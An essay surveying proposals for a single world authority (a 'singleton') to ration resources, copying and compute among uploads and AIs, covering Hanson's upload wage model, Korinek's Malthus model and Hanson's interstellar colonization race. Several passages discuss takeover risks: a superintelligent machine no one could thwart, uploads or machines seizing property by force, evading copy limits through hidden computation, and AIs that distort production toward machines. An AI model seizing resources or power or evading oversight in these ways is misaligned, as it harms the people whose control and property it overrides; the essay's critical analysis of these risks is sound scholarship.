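# A single authority over natural resources, reproduction and computation in a future of uploads and AIs

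## The proposal and the problems it is meant to solve

An upload is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one yet. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) describes how technicians might freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices. Software would turn the scans into a map of the neurons and the strengths of their connections, which a large enough computer would then run. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) says this would require little understanding of the brain beyond how its smallest parts work, much as a programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works.

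An upload would be software, and software is easy to copy. A human couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. A copy of an upload would be an adult from the start, with the original's memories and skills, and could make copies of its own. An AI with a mind could copy itself in the same way. Both would be digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers. Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, allow that a few digital minds might already exist in some very limited form, but they write mainly about future ones.

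Each running copy of an upload or AI needs compute, the hardware and energy that run programs, which comes from a finite stock of matter and energy. If copying takes minutes, the number of minds could very soon approach the limit that stock can support, and whoever moved first could take most of it. One proposal is for a single highest authority to allocate resources and limit reproduction and computation. Bostrom calls a world order with such an authority a singleton.

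Bostrom thinks that a population of uploads could double in days or less. He notes in a footnote that unchecked reproduction is exponential, while expansion can add resources only polynomially, at a rate of about t², where t is time. For example, suppose the population doubles every day and civilisation expands in all directions at the speed of light, the physical limit. Between the first day and the thirtieth, the volume of space within reach grows 27,000-fold, since volume grows with the cube of time, while the population doubles 29 times and grows about 537-million-fold.

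The population could never outgrow its supply of computers, because every upload needs hardware to run on. Population growth would instead lower average income. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, an article on Hanson's later book about an upload economy, puts subsistence for an upload at the cost of energy plus rent on its hardware. A population is in a Malthusian condition when it has grown until its average income is close to subsistence. The term comes from the political economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), who argued that higher wages would lead workers to have more surviving children, who would then push wages back down.

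Over the last two centuries the economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom's explanation is that people want fewer children than they could support and cannot produce them quickly anyway. Copying would remove the second obstacle at once. It would not by itself make everyone poor, because the economy might also grow faster. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes a world able to duplicate people, in which the economy could double every year or even every month until it reaches physical limits. Hanson (1999), in the mailing-list post *Re: Uploaded memories*, says the test is whether population grows faster or slower than the economy as a whole. He had argued a year earlier, in *Re: overpopulation - more* (1998), that once the possible rate of reproduction is high enough, the Malthusian outcome hardly depends on how high it is. That seems right for the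 long run, but it leaves open how long a boom might last first and whether minds that could copy themselves would want to.

### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, takes the term "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. He uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers have no authority above them.

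Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so much more capable than everyone else that nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for a moral code. For example, a code might require its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents follow it and can check on one another, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread until everyone obeys it. If it then produces coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole world, it counts as the "agency", even though it has no officials.

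The concept of a singleton is wider than world government. A machine singleton might enforce a few background rules and otherwise leave its inhabitants alone, so that they hardly noticed it. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, because it would have rivals at its own level. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

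Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a widely shared moral code. In the comments under *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one reader objected that if such a code is enough, then we already live in a singleton and there is nothing to argue about. Bostrom's wording contains an answer, since the code has to be prescriptive enough to coordinate action at the level of world society, and present-day morality plainly does not stop arms races. But the objection has some force against anyone who defends "a singleton" in general. The only ability Bostrom claims for all singletons is that they can solve global coordination problems, in which each party gains by doing something that leaves everybody worse off if all do it. An authority that rations matter and forbids copying is far more specific and needs its own defence.

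### Three failures

The case for such an authority draws on three possible problems: population could outgrow resources, users could waste an unowned resource in a race to claim it, or one owner could end up with nearly everything. Writers often move between these in a single paragraph, so readers can easily mistake them for one problem. A small invented example helps to distinguish them.

Ten uploads live on a station with 1,000 kilowatts of power and the hardware to use it. A mind needs one kilowatt to stay running and productive. Each upload owns 100 kilowatts, and nobody can take another's share.

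Suppose each of the ten doubles its numbers every day, dividing its power equally among its copies. After six days every family has 64 members with about 1.6 kilowatts each. No family can double again on the seventh day, because that would make 128 members and its power can support only 100. The station is now in a Malthusian condition, although its owners have wasted nothing and the ten families remain exactly equal.

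Suppose instead that none of the ten minds copies itself, but that 1,000 tonnes of ice drift nearby, useful as fuel and belonging to no one. The ice is a commons, a resource open to many users in which one user's take leaves less for the others. A slow tug burns a tenth of its cargo on the way home. A fast tug burns nine tenths but gets to the ice first. Anyone who sends a slow tug will find the ice gone, so all ten send fast ones. Each collects 100 tonnes and brings home ten. Together they end up with 100 tonnes instead of the 900 they would have had with slow tugs, even though there are still only ten minds, with equal holdings and plenty of power.

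In a third version, without ice or copying, one upload designs a better chip, earns more than the others, and buys them out until it owns 982 kilowatts and each of the other nine has two. Every transaction was voluntary. Average income is still 100 kilowatts, a hundred times subsistence, so a statistician checking only for Malthusian conditions would conclude that the station was doing very well.

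Hanson's upload paper is the main source on the first failure. On the second, Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models colonists who spread between stars when nobody enforces property rights in places that nobody has reached. Whoever lands first gets the site, so the frontier comes to consist of those who travel fastest. His *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) argues that how our descendants treat the cosmic commons, the matter and energy in space that nobody yet owns, depends on how strongly they coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) suggests one route to the third failure. New kinds of capital, such as ownership of minds, AI systems and compute, might at first bring much higher returns than anything people can own today, and the owners of today's capital might not manage to switch to them in time.

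It is debatable whether the crowded station is a failure. Hanson thinks an upload who makes many copies shows that she prefers many poorer selves to one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children. This is a fair reply when the copier is the one made worse off, but a weaker one when others are, for instance because the new copies compete for their jobs.

The remedies differ too. A limit on copying would have saved the crowded station but would not have prevented the sprint for the ice or the buyout. Firm title to the ice would have stopped the sprint, but the crowded station filled up despite having firm title to everything. Some remedies for one failure can worsen another. Yudkowsky wants a central system of property rights that would sell off the universe to the highest bidder, because he expects a race to burn the cosmic commons without one. An auction would end the race,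 but it may also give most of the universe to one bidder if that bidder is much richer than the rest. A guaranteed income is the obvious remedy for extreme inequality, but Bostrom and Shulman (2023) note in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a society with digital minds could sustain one only if it regulated reproduction, and that it would need to do so in the short run.

There is therefore some reason to want one body that handles all three. But none of the main authors describes that body in full, and the proposal combines parts from people who disagree. Bostrom's note on singletons lists the colonisation race, extreme inequality, arms races and harmful evolution among the problems to solve, but not population growth. That comes up in his paper on evolution, as a step in the argument that only a singleton could control where evolution leads. Hanson, who worked out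 two of the three failures, argues against banning uploads or prohibiting their copying, and would rather tax them if politicians must act. Yudkowsky is mostly concerned with the race and the burden of endless defence and deterrence.

### What the authority would have to control

Put the parts together and the authority needs command of land, matter and energy, of the creation of new beings, and of compute.

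Control over land, matter and energy is the part of the proposal closest to what governments already do, and Bostrom's definition includes it under taxation and territorial allocation. The authority's control would have to reach further than a government's does now, because preventing a race means deciding who gets an unclaimed place before anybody arrives there. Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce such a decision against vessels moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

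The authority would control the creation of digital minds because they can be copied quickly. It would also control the reproduction of living things, because biological reproduction may not stay slow. Hanson mentions artificial wombs, and Bostrom expects that technology could radically shorten the whole process. But the rules need not be identical. Bostrom and Shulman argue that two minds with the same moral status can still need different rules on reproduction, because one is much easier to copy.

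There are two reasons to treat compute separately from matter and energy. The first is that people could evade a law against copying. Hanson warns that covert uploading and copying might go on even under a world government, perhaps hidden by cryptography, so the authority can enforce such a law only to the extent that it knows what computers are doing. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. They offer this very tentatively, like all their propositions, and decline to endorse it officially. The second reason is that the number of minds does not determine how much they consume. A mind can run faster if it pays for more hardware, and one upload running at a thousand times normal speed may use as much compute as a thousand ordinary ones. An authority that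 limited the number of minds but ignored compute could therefore run out of resources even with the population on target.

### A monopoly against monopoly

The scheme would concentrate power to an extraordinary degree, even though one of its purposes is to prevent concentrations of power. To stop the chip designer on the station from acquiring 982 kilowatts, somebody has to be able to take kilowatts away from any of the ten, and anyone who can do that can take all 1,000.

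Bostrom sees the difficulty. One of his reasons for favouring a singleton is that a state, an elite or an individual might otherwise gain a decisive technological lead and appropriate enormous resources, and he notes that the winner might thereby become a singleton. Both the danger and the proposed remedy can therefore be singletons. He distinguishes them by timing, because a singleton that people set up before anyone has the lead could share the benefits more equitably. This is plausible, since people who do not know who will win have a reason to agree on fair terms. But it does not explain what would hold the authority to those terms afterwards, when by definition nobody could threaten it and no rival could correct it if it were bad.

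One commenter on Yudkowsky's post applied Lord Acton's dictum that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and said he would accept contending powers and many incidental casualties over any singleton he could think of. If a group controlled the singleton, he added, the struggle to control that group would become the only politics that mattered. *Seq Rerun Singletons Rule OK* summarises Yudkowsky's view as being that a singleton which does nothing nasty is possible, and may be preferable to many agents whose only security is constant defence. Someone replied in support of that view that corruption by power is a human tendency, and that an AI built without it would not develop it. The same person conceded that building such an AI is hard, and that trusting the people who set it up is not simple either. Whoever writes the AI's instructions would then hold the monopoly, and Acton's dictum certainly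 applies to them.

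## Hanson's upload economy: copying until wages reach subsistence

One reason to accept such a dangerous monopoly is the fear that free copying would make nearly everybody poor. In 1994, Hanson used mostly ordinary labour economics to work out how wages could fall that far, although he did not think this was a reason to forbid copying. He assumed that uploads would arrive before anyone could write software as intelligent as a person, so human minds would remain the main source of valuable work. He also assumed that uploads could borrow money and that nobody would stop them from copying themselves.

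### When a copy pays for itself

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she is indifferent to having more people like herself around. She would keep her job, her spouse and any unique possessions, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. That depends on whether the copy's wages, plus interest on its endowment (the resources a new mind holds at its creation), would cover some minimum standard of living.

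A copy's endowment can be negative, meaning that it starts in debt. If wages are high enough, a lender can pay for the copy's hardware and the copy can repay the loan from its earnings. Let w be the yearly wage, c the yearly loan payment and m the lowest yearly income, after that payment, at which an upload would agree to be copied. She agrees as long as w − c is at least m. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she is a lawyer, lawyers earn $100,000 a year, the loan payment is $10,000 and her minimum is $20,000. The copy would have $70,000 above her minimum, so she agrees. Each new lawyer lowers the wage slightly, and she keeps agreeing to more copies until it reaches $30,000.

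She may also care about having copies for their own sake, perhaps enjoying their company but disliking the competition for work. Hanson includes both feelings in her minimum, so they change the wage at which she stops making copies but not the process that lowers wages to that point.

Most lawyers might find copying themselves repellent, but their refusal would make little difference to wages. Suppose only one upload in a market of ten million lawyers is willing to copy herself. If she and her copies double their numbers every month, they will outnumber all the others after 24 months. Hanson concludes that wages would quickly fall to near the lowest wage any upload willing to copy herself would work for. There would be more contract lawyers than before, but many of the original ones would be out of work, and a large fraction of the profession would be copies of one person. A footnote adds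 that this requires enough willing copiers that they cannot conspire to keep wages high.

Several things would slow this down. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so Hanson expects janitors' jobs to be safe for longer than programmers'. A million workers who think alike may do badly at creative work, although a standardised worker might find it easier to build a reputation in contract law. New workers also have to learn each job, mostly from colleagues. But even if no upload had trained for an occupation, a lender could finance the training of one and recover the cost from many copies, provided the occupation paid well enough.

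According to Ramez Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, OpenAI ran around 10,000 AI agents at once for 88 hours on a single mathematics problem in 2026. Naam argues that extra agents add speed but that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. If uploads were similar, the value of each further copy would fall sooner on such problems.

### Which values win

Hanson describes two limits that could stop population growth. Growth would reach a limit of values if almost no capable upload thought a copy worth making at the going wage. It would reach a limit of subsistence if uploads could not live on less, because a lower standard of living would reduce their productivity so much that they could no longer afford even that lower standard. If the lawyer could keep working on $5,000 a year but thinks a life on that income isn't worth starting, her $20,000 minimum is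 a limit of values and the $5,000 is a limit of subsistence.

Hanson grants that few people who would make productive uploads would now work for subsistence wages, so with today's values the population would stop growing well before wages fell that far. But he expects wages to keep falling because copying would change which values are common. When the wage reaches $30,000, the lawyer stops making copies, but a colleague with a minimum of $10,000 continues, and her copies inherit that minimum. As wages fall, fewer kinds of upload keep multiplying. Before long, the dominant values would be those of the few original uploads who were willing to work for the least.

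Biological reproduction could do the same thing, but very slowly. Hanson discusses the worry that small minorities who want very large families will eventually dominate the population, and mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. But a few centuries contain only about a dozen generations, and children often reject their parents' values. Uploads would have much shorter generations and would inherit values much more faithfully. Lenders would speed this up further, because they want their money back and would look for capable candidates with the most extreme and pliable values.

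This does not make uploads as poor as possible. Hanson expects the winners to be those who get the highest long-term return for their whole lineage. Uploads who copied themselves wildly, just because they liked the idea, would gain numbers at first but then lose ground, because many of their copies would be bad investments. Those too reluctant to copy themselves would also lose ground. The winners would still spend money on leisure where it paid for itself in better work, but would give up "frills" that did not.

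Hanson also expects attitudes to death to change. If a copy took on a risky venture, failed, ran out of money and lost its hardware, most people now would say it had died. Hanson thinks selection would favour uploads who saw this as losing the memories formed since they were last copied, like forgetting a party after drinking too much. He thinks the desire for children may be the hardest to change, although children would be a poor investment compared with copies of trained adults.

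One objection is that lenders and employers, unlike natural selection, can plan ahead. *The Selfish Machine* makes this point about AIs, in reply to an argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. Intelligent planners can select for docility, obedience and non-aggression, so even a ruthless market might not favour selfish AIs. The paper accepts that AIs reproducing in the wild without supervision could be a grave danger. This is a good reply to someone who expects markets to breed aggressive machines, but it hardly affects Hanson's forecast, because his lenders want docile workers who ask for very little.

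Planners also need to know what they are selecting. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy in which firms use AI to help produce and promote more AI. Machines that distort production in favour of machines can displace those that produce efficiently. If AI systems are not perfectly transparent, the only stable competitive equilibrium pushes consumption down to catastrophic levels, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In this model, competition between firms does not correct the problem on its own.

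### How long the room would last

Even a very large supply of energy would not allow many doublings. In a podcast conversation with Rob Wiblin, Carl Shulman estimates how much energy advanced AIs and robots could use. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the Earth's atmosphere. Capturing 5% or 10% of that would provide about a million watts for every person now alive. A human brain uses 20 watts, so if computers were as efficient as brains, each person's share could run the equivalent of 50,000 human brains. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity for shedding heat as the Earth.

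He uses these figures to show how rich such a society could be. But a population needs only about 31 doublings to grow 2 billion-fold. If it had already filled the Earth's energy budget and doubled once a month, it would fill the solar system's in about 31 months. Starting from a single upload, it would first need about 49 doublings to fill the Earth's budget, so the whole process would take less than seven years. One doubling a month is an assumption, and Hanson notes that uploads could multiply only as fast as factories could build their hardware. At one doubling a year, the process would take about 80 years.

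More efficient hardware would not help for long. Hanson imagines an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall that thinks about 260 times as fast as a person and uses about 16 watts. That is about 0.06 watts per mind at human speed, or about 1/325 of what a human brain needs. A population that doubled every month would use up that gain in less than nine months.

Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits how fast resources can grow. A civilisation that expands at that speed can reach a volume that grows with the cube of time, so if matter is spread evenly through space, its resources after t years are R = kt³, where k is a constant. They grow by 3kt² a year, and dividing by R gives a growth rate of 3/t. That is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after 1,000 years, when the next doubling would take about 260 years. After three centuries, a population growing by 1% a year would be growing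 faster than its resources. Real matter comes in clumps, so growth would be uneven, but better spaceships could not raise the limit, because the calculation already assumes the fastest possible travel.

These figures show that rapid copying could not continue for long, but they do not show that minds would keep copying until they were poor. They also do not settle whether the speed of copying matters, which Hanson debated with the writer Damien Broderick on the Extropians mailing list in July 1998. Broderick described a novel he had co-written in which people could travel instantly to any planet and, by the year 4004, had filled every Earth-like planet in the universe with about 2 billion people each. He calculated that allowing 2 trillion per planet would add only ten doublings and delay the limit to about 4300. He called Hanson's scenario so drastic that almost any outcome would be plausible.

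Hanson argued in reply that the exact speed hardly matters. Broderick responded that by "outcome" he had meant the effect on the world. An upload might need an expensive supercomputer, he said, or it might run on a good personal computer of 2025, with a tenth of the literate population carrying a copy on their belts, or on hardware the size of a grain of sand that cost no more than sand. Hanson replied that these possibilities changed the size of the hardware, the initial number of uploads and perhaps their speed, but not the main prediction of subsistence wages.

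Even if wages end up at subsistence either way, the differences Broderick describes would matter a great deal to anyone living through the change or trying to govern it. Inspectors could find a supercomputer more easily than a grain of sand, and a slow start would give people time to acquire shares in the new economy. Hanson's case against delaying uploads depends on such differences, because he argues that cheaper hardware at the start would make the change more sudden and more unequal.

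### Machines, people and land

Hanson's essay contains no formal model, but economists have since built one in which two populations compete for the same scarce resources. The model revives an old idea, which *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains by describing a pre-industrial economy with a fixed supply of land and almost stagnant technology. Each extra worker added less to output than the last, and the population grew until this addition, the marginal product of labour, was just enough for one person to live on. Land was then far more valuable relative to labour than it is today. The Industrial Revolution made labour the scarce factor, and wages rose with output.

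Machines that can do all human work might make labour plentiful again. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz discuss that possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2018), where they speculate about how to save humanity from a "Malthusian destiny". Korinek's slides *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) contain the formal model. In it, humans and machines both supply labour and use up goods, and each population grows or shrinks according to how many goods its members get. Subsistence is the amount per member at which a population stays constant. The model does not require machines to want offspring or anything else.

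In the simplest version the economy makes one good, and output is

Y = Tᵅ(AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

Here Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivities, and T is a fixed factor such as land or energy. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the share of output that goes to the owners of T in a competitive market. Adding the two kinds of labour together means a machine can fully replace a human. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) lists land, space, minerals and solar radiation among the fixed factors. Chips and the equipment that makes them may be the bottleneck for a while, but industry can produce more of them.

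Let sₕ and sₘ be the subsistence needs of a human and a machine. Starting from an economy of humans alone, a machine's wages cover its subsistence only if (1 − α)Aₘ/sₘ is at least Aₕ/sₕ. The factor 1 − α appears because humans also collect rent on the land, while the machine has to live on its wages. If α is one third, a machine's productivity relative to its needs, Aₘ/sₘ, must be at least one and a half times a human's. Past that point machines can benefit people, because if humans own all the land, the rents can support more humans than could have lived without machines. Korinek suggests describing the machines in this case either as human property or as "emancipated but broke".

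If machines live on their earnings alone, they multiply until each earns only its subsistence cost, sₘ. A human does Aₕ/Aₘ as much work as a machine, so a human earns sₘAₕ/Aₘ. Each time machines' productivity doubles while their needs stay the same, the human wage halves. People with no other income eventually cannot support themselves.

Korinek finds that, in general, if machine productivity keeps growing, the marginal product of human labour and the number of humans both tend to zero. The exceptions are when humans keep all the rents because machines have no property rights, when machines have no use for any of the fixed factors needed to make what humans consume, and when human labour remains essential for making something machines need.

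The model is doubtful for humans, because people in rich countries do not have more children whenever they can afford them. Hanson mentions Europe's declining populations but thinks they are a temporary aberration. The model is more convincing for machines, because somebody will usually build another one if it earns more than it costs. This part of the model also doesn't depend on Hanson's account of changing values, since a human worker can be priced out even if machines have no values. Whether that ruins her depends on what she owns.

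Korinek's later slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), list three possible policies: regular subsistence incomes for humans, a "human reservation" in which people hold restricted property rights, and steering technological progress. The restrictions would presumably keep people from losing their land by selling it.

### Would minds go along with it?

Hanson admits that it is hard to predict how much uploads would want copies. Broderick thought many people would shudder at the idea while others would like nothing better. Copying might appeal to more people if the copies did not face a lifetime of poverty. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* suggests that a temporary copy could finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running very slowly to save money. But a slow retirement still uses some compute, and a family of copies that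 skipped it could charge less. Hanson's argument needs only a few willing copiers, so evidence that most people would refuse barely weakens it. Evidence that those few would be bad at their jobs or unable to borrow would weaken it more.

Hanson expects that some copy families would limit their own copying. A family could decide centrally how many copies to make, so that members did not undercut one another, and charge enough to recover the cost of training the original. This works as long as nobody else offers a similar service. If two families offer equally good lawyers, each gains by making more copies while the other holds back, so an agreement between them needs someone to enforce it. Hanson also warns that pirates who stole even one copy could duplicate it millions of times and torture the duplicates into slave labour.

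A reader's comment on *Ems Like Alters?*, an Overcoming Bias post in which Hanson restates his forecast, raises a better objection to the prediction of low incomes. Land was the scarce factor in Malthus's world, so landowners collected the rents. In an upload economy, the scarce factor might be the design of an exceptionally good mind, and that mind's descendants could collect the rents if they held the rights to the design. The commenter concludes that the result is extremely sensitive to how property rights are allocated. This seems right for a mind that nobody can match, but it is less reassuring for contract lawyers, because the best upload may be only slightly better than the tenth best, and clients will not pay much for the difference.

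Whether a poor copy is worse off than no copy depends partly on consent. The original and the copy are the same person until they separate, so the copy begins life having just agreed to be made. Hanson's lawyer must also expect the copy to think its life worth living. And subsistence need not mean squalor, since Hanson thinks billions of tiny uploads could live in one high-rise with plenty of room for all.

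But selection weakens the evidence from consent. After many rounds of copying, nearly every upload would descend from someone who had agreed to a hard life. If they said they were glad to exist, that would be a reason to believe them, but not a reason for people with other values to choose the same life. Comparing a copy's life only with never being made is also too narrow. The same energy could support one upload at a hundred times subsistence, ten at ten times subsistence, or a hundred at subsistence. The hundred would rather exist than not, but that does not make supporting them the best use of the energy.

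In a harsher version of the forecast in Hanson's post, employers make millions of cheap copies of an expensively trained upload and evict them when their training becomes obsolete. He expects people to accept this because morality adapts to economic pressure. His example is that clinicians routinely try to eliminate the extra personalities of a patient with multiple personality, and the public does not object. This is some evidence about what people will tolerate, but it does not show that they would be right to tolerate the evictions, and the comparison works only for someone who already thinks that an extra personality is a person.

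### Hanson's case against bans

Hanson would permit copying and make sure that ordinary people owned part of what the copies produced. Uploads would reduce the value of human labour but increase total wealth enough that almost everyone could be better off. For example, a programmer might earn $60,000 from her job and $10,000 from shares. If uploads cut her wage to $6,000 but her income from shares grew tenfold in the larger economy, her total income would rise from $70,000 to $106,000. A colleague with the same wage but no shares would be left with $6,000.

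He therefore wants people to own shares in firms that lend to uploads, so that part of each copy's wages would reach them as loan repayments. This requires enough competition among uploads, and laws that allow lenders to protect themselves, for instance by refusing credit to anyone whose copies have deliberately defaulted. People with few savings could exchange a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. They would have to do this early, since nobody will pay much for a lawyer's future wages once a million copies of another lawyer are on the market. Hanson concedes that people might fail to diversify and then demand that politicians fix their mistake.

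In that case he prefers a tax on uploads and copies, with the proceeds going to those who would otherwise lose. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than without uploads. He cautions that governments have often failed to identify the losers from a change like this, and that if each copy counts as a person, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He also warns against especially heavy taxes on uploads, because harsh treatment makes revolt more likely.

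Hanson opposes prohibiting uploads and would rather speed up the technology. Without a world government or strong international agreements, he argues, some country would develop uploads anyway. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first few uploads could run very fast and copy themselves at once, gaining experience and a reputation before anyone else could compete. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might then fill almost every kind of job. Delay would therefore increase inequality, and the more sudden change would also raise the risk of military and social conflict.

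These are good arguments against a temporary ban in one country, but they are weaker against the authority Bostrom has in mind. A singleton could stop other countries from going ahead, if it could find hidden copies. A lasting limit on copies per upload would also prevent copies of a few dozen people from filling every job. Hanson could still object that such a limit would reduce wealth and prevent the creation of copies who would have been glad to exist.

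Hanson's own scheme also needs protection, because shares are worth nothing if uploads refuse to repay their loans and seize everyone else's property. Korinek likewise notes that machines could gain resources outside the market, through superior intelligence or brute force. Hanson compares the danger to short people rising up one night to kill all the tall ones. Short people could do this, but they have tall friends and know that another group, such as blond people, might be killed next. He would therefore integrate uploads into ordinary society instead of banishing them to space or the seas. This is sensible if uploads are as varied as short people, but less reassuring if nearly all of them are copies of a few dozen individuals, because a few dozen loyal families would find it much easier to agree on a revolt.

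## Hanson's race to the stars: wasting resources that nobody owns

A revolt takes property from its owners, but most of the matter and energy in space has no owner, so whoever reaches it first can use it without taking it from anyone. In 1998, Hanson modelled what colonists would do with such unowned resources. He was trying to explain why astronomers see no aliens, and he thought most astronomers relied too much on their own intuitions about societies. Some assumed that life fills every available niche, while others assumed that any civilisation old enough to cross the galaxy would have outgrown the wish to expand. Hanson let colonists choose among many strategies and asked which ones would survive at the edge of a long expansion.

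### Seeds, oases and the leading edge

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 chapter by Hanson, models colonization in a space that is nearly empty apart from "oases" such as stars. A colony begins when a "seed" lands at an oasis and starts turning local matter and energy into equipment. Later the colony launches seeds of its own. A seed could be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. In the model, technology has stopped improving and nobody enforces property rights in virgin oases, so the first seed to land at one keeps it.

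When one group of colonists spends an extra century at every star building concert halls and another group doesn't, the second group reaches the next stars first. If descendants mostly share their ancestors' habits, after enough generations everyone at the leading edge will descend from colonists who kept up the highest sustainable average speed. This will happen even if nobody is trying to win, because slower colonists will fall behind.

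The mathematics starts from a single colony. After s years it has resources R(s). Each seed costs C, so the colony can launch R(s)/C of them. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy some in flight, and A(x) is the number that must set out for one, on average, to survive a journey of x light years. The average number of new colonies that each colony founds is therefore

G = R(s) / (C × A(x))

One generation lasts T = s + x/v, the stay plus the flight, where v is the speed of a seed. The leading edge advances at x/T. Colonists there die out if G is below 1. If G is above 1, some of them can leave a little earlier or aim a little further, still replace themselves, and pull ahead. So the fastest sustainable strategy has G equal to 1, which means that however many seeds a colony launches, on average one survives to found another colony.

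Colonists at the leading edge choose s and x so that

s × g = x × m

where g is the colony's growth rate when the seeds leave and m is the rate at which seeds are failing, per light year, when they land. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Let a colony's resources after s years be s³ units, let a seed cost 1,000 units, and let a tenth of the surviving seeds fail per light year, so that A(x) is e to the power 0.1x. Seeds fly at 0.9 of the speed of light.

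| Length of each hop | Stay at each oasis | Seeds launched per survivor | Speed of the leading edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 14 years | about 3 | 0.40 of light speed |
| 30 light years | 27 years | about 20 | 0.50 of light speed |
| 60 light years | 74 years | about 400 | 0.43 of light speed |

Colonists who make short hops must stop often to gather resources for the next launch, and those who make long hops must build hundreds of seeds to replace the ones they lose. Colonists who hop 30 light-years outpace both. By the time their colony launches its seeds, its growth has slowed from 30% a year in its tenth year to about 11%. Hanson shows that, if seeds fail at a constant rate, leading-edge colonists always wait to launch until local growth starts to slow.

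A colony gains by waiting as long as its capital grows faster than the value of a seed falls with delay. Once the two rates are equal, it should convert nearly all its capital into seeds and launch them together. In the example, the colony spends about 20,000 units on 20 seeds and loses 19 of them.

Colonists would also devote a lot of resources to making their seeds tougher. Halving the failure rate reduces the number of seeds needed to its square root. By Hanson's calculation, a trillion ordinary seeds are therefore worth the same as a million with half the failure rate, or a thousand with a quarter of it.

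If a colony in the example kept a tenth of its resources to enjoy, it would have to stay about a year longer at each oasis, and its descendants would advance about 1.6% more slowly. By the time the leaders had gone 10,000 light years, these descendants would be about 160 light years behind, more than five hops, and would find the good sites taken.

Most colonists eventually fall behind, through bad luck if nothing else. Their seeds risk arriving at oases that others already occupy. Hanson finds that each generation stays longer than the last before launching. If the toughness of seeds is fixed, each generation also launches more seeds, at lower speeds. But as long as these colonists keep their ancestors' preferences, they keep trying to reach the leading edge of colonization instead of settling down. He compares the process to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning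 trunks mostly untouched.

### When coordination has to happen

In the 2008 chapter, Hanson says the crucial era for coordination begins once competitive travel between stars is possible. At first, if the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, it could punish colonists who break the rules by sending richer and better-equipped ships after them. Once growth slows and everyone has the same technology, later ships are no faster than earlier ones, and colonists who are far enough ahead can ignore threats and rewards from home. Long-range weapons are also less of a worry, because a distant target can dodge them by moving unpredictably.

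At the opposite extreme, Hanson imagines a strong central government that keeps all colonists nearly alike for a million years. Each colonist would work to stop neighbours, descendants and its own future self from changing. If they all wanted colonisation to be slow, it would be slow. He also expects some cooperation without a government, because groups whose members avoid aiming at the same oasis would expand faster than those whose members get in each other's way, though this kind of cooperation would help the race along.

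Hanson sees at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years, but he does not claim that the race is likely. He assumes that nobody can quickly reuse the resources spent on launching seeds, so his assumptions already include some of the waste. He also assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light years in one voyage, so there are many stops and many rounds of selection.

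Hanson is more hopeful in the 2008 chapter about the regions behind the edge. Stragglers in the earlier paper leave as soon as they can, but in the chapter a few may give up the chase and stay, and selection works only weakly against staying. If even a few colonists remained at every occupied oasis, those regions would soon be "lively and full" instead of dead and empty, though they would lack the resources the first wave had used up.

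### The price of a little more speed

How much energy would colonists spend to arrive slightly sooner? Consider a journey of 1,000 light years. At 0.99 of light speed it takes about 1,010 years, and at 0.999 it takes about 1,001, so the faster ship arrives about nine years earlier. The kinetic energy of a ship of mass m is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

A ship at 0.999 of light speed needs about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy as one at 0.99, because its Lorentz factor γ is about 22.4 rather than 7.1. Going on to 0.9999 would save about 11 more months over a thousand light years and multiply the energy by another 3.3. Over a billion light years, however, going from 0.99 to 0.999 would save about nine million years, plenty of time to occupy a galaxy.

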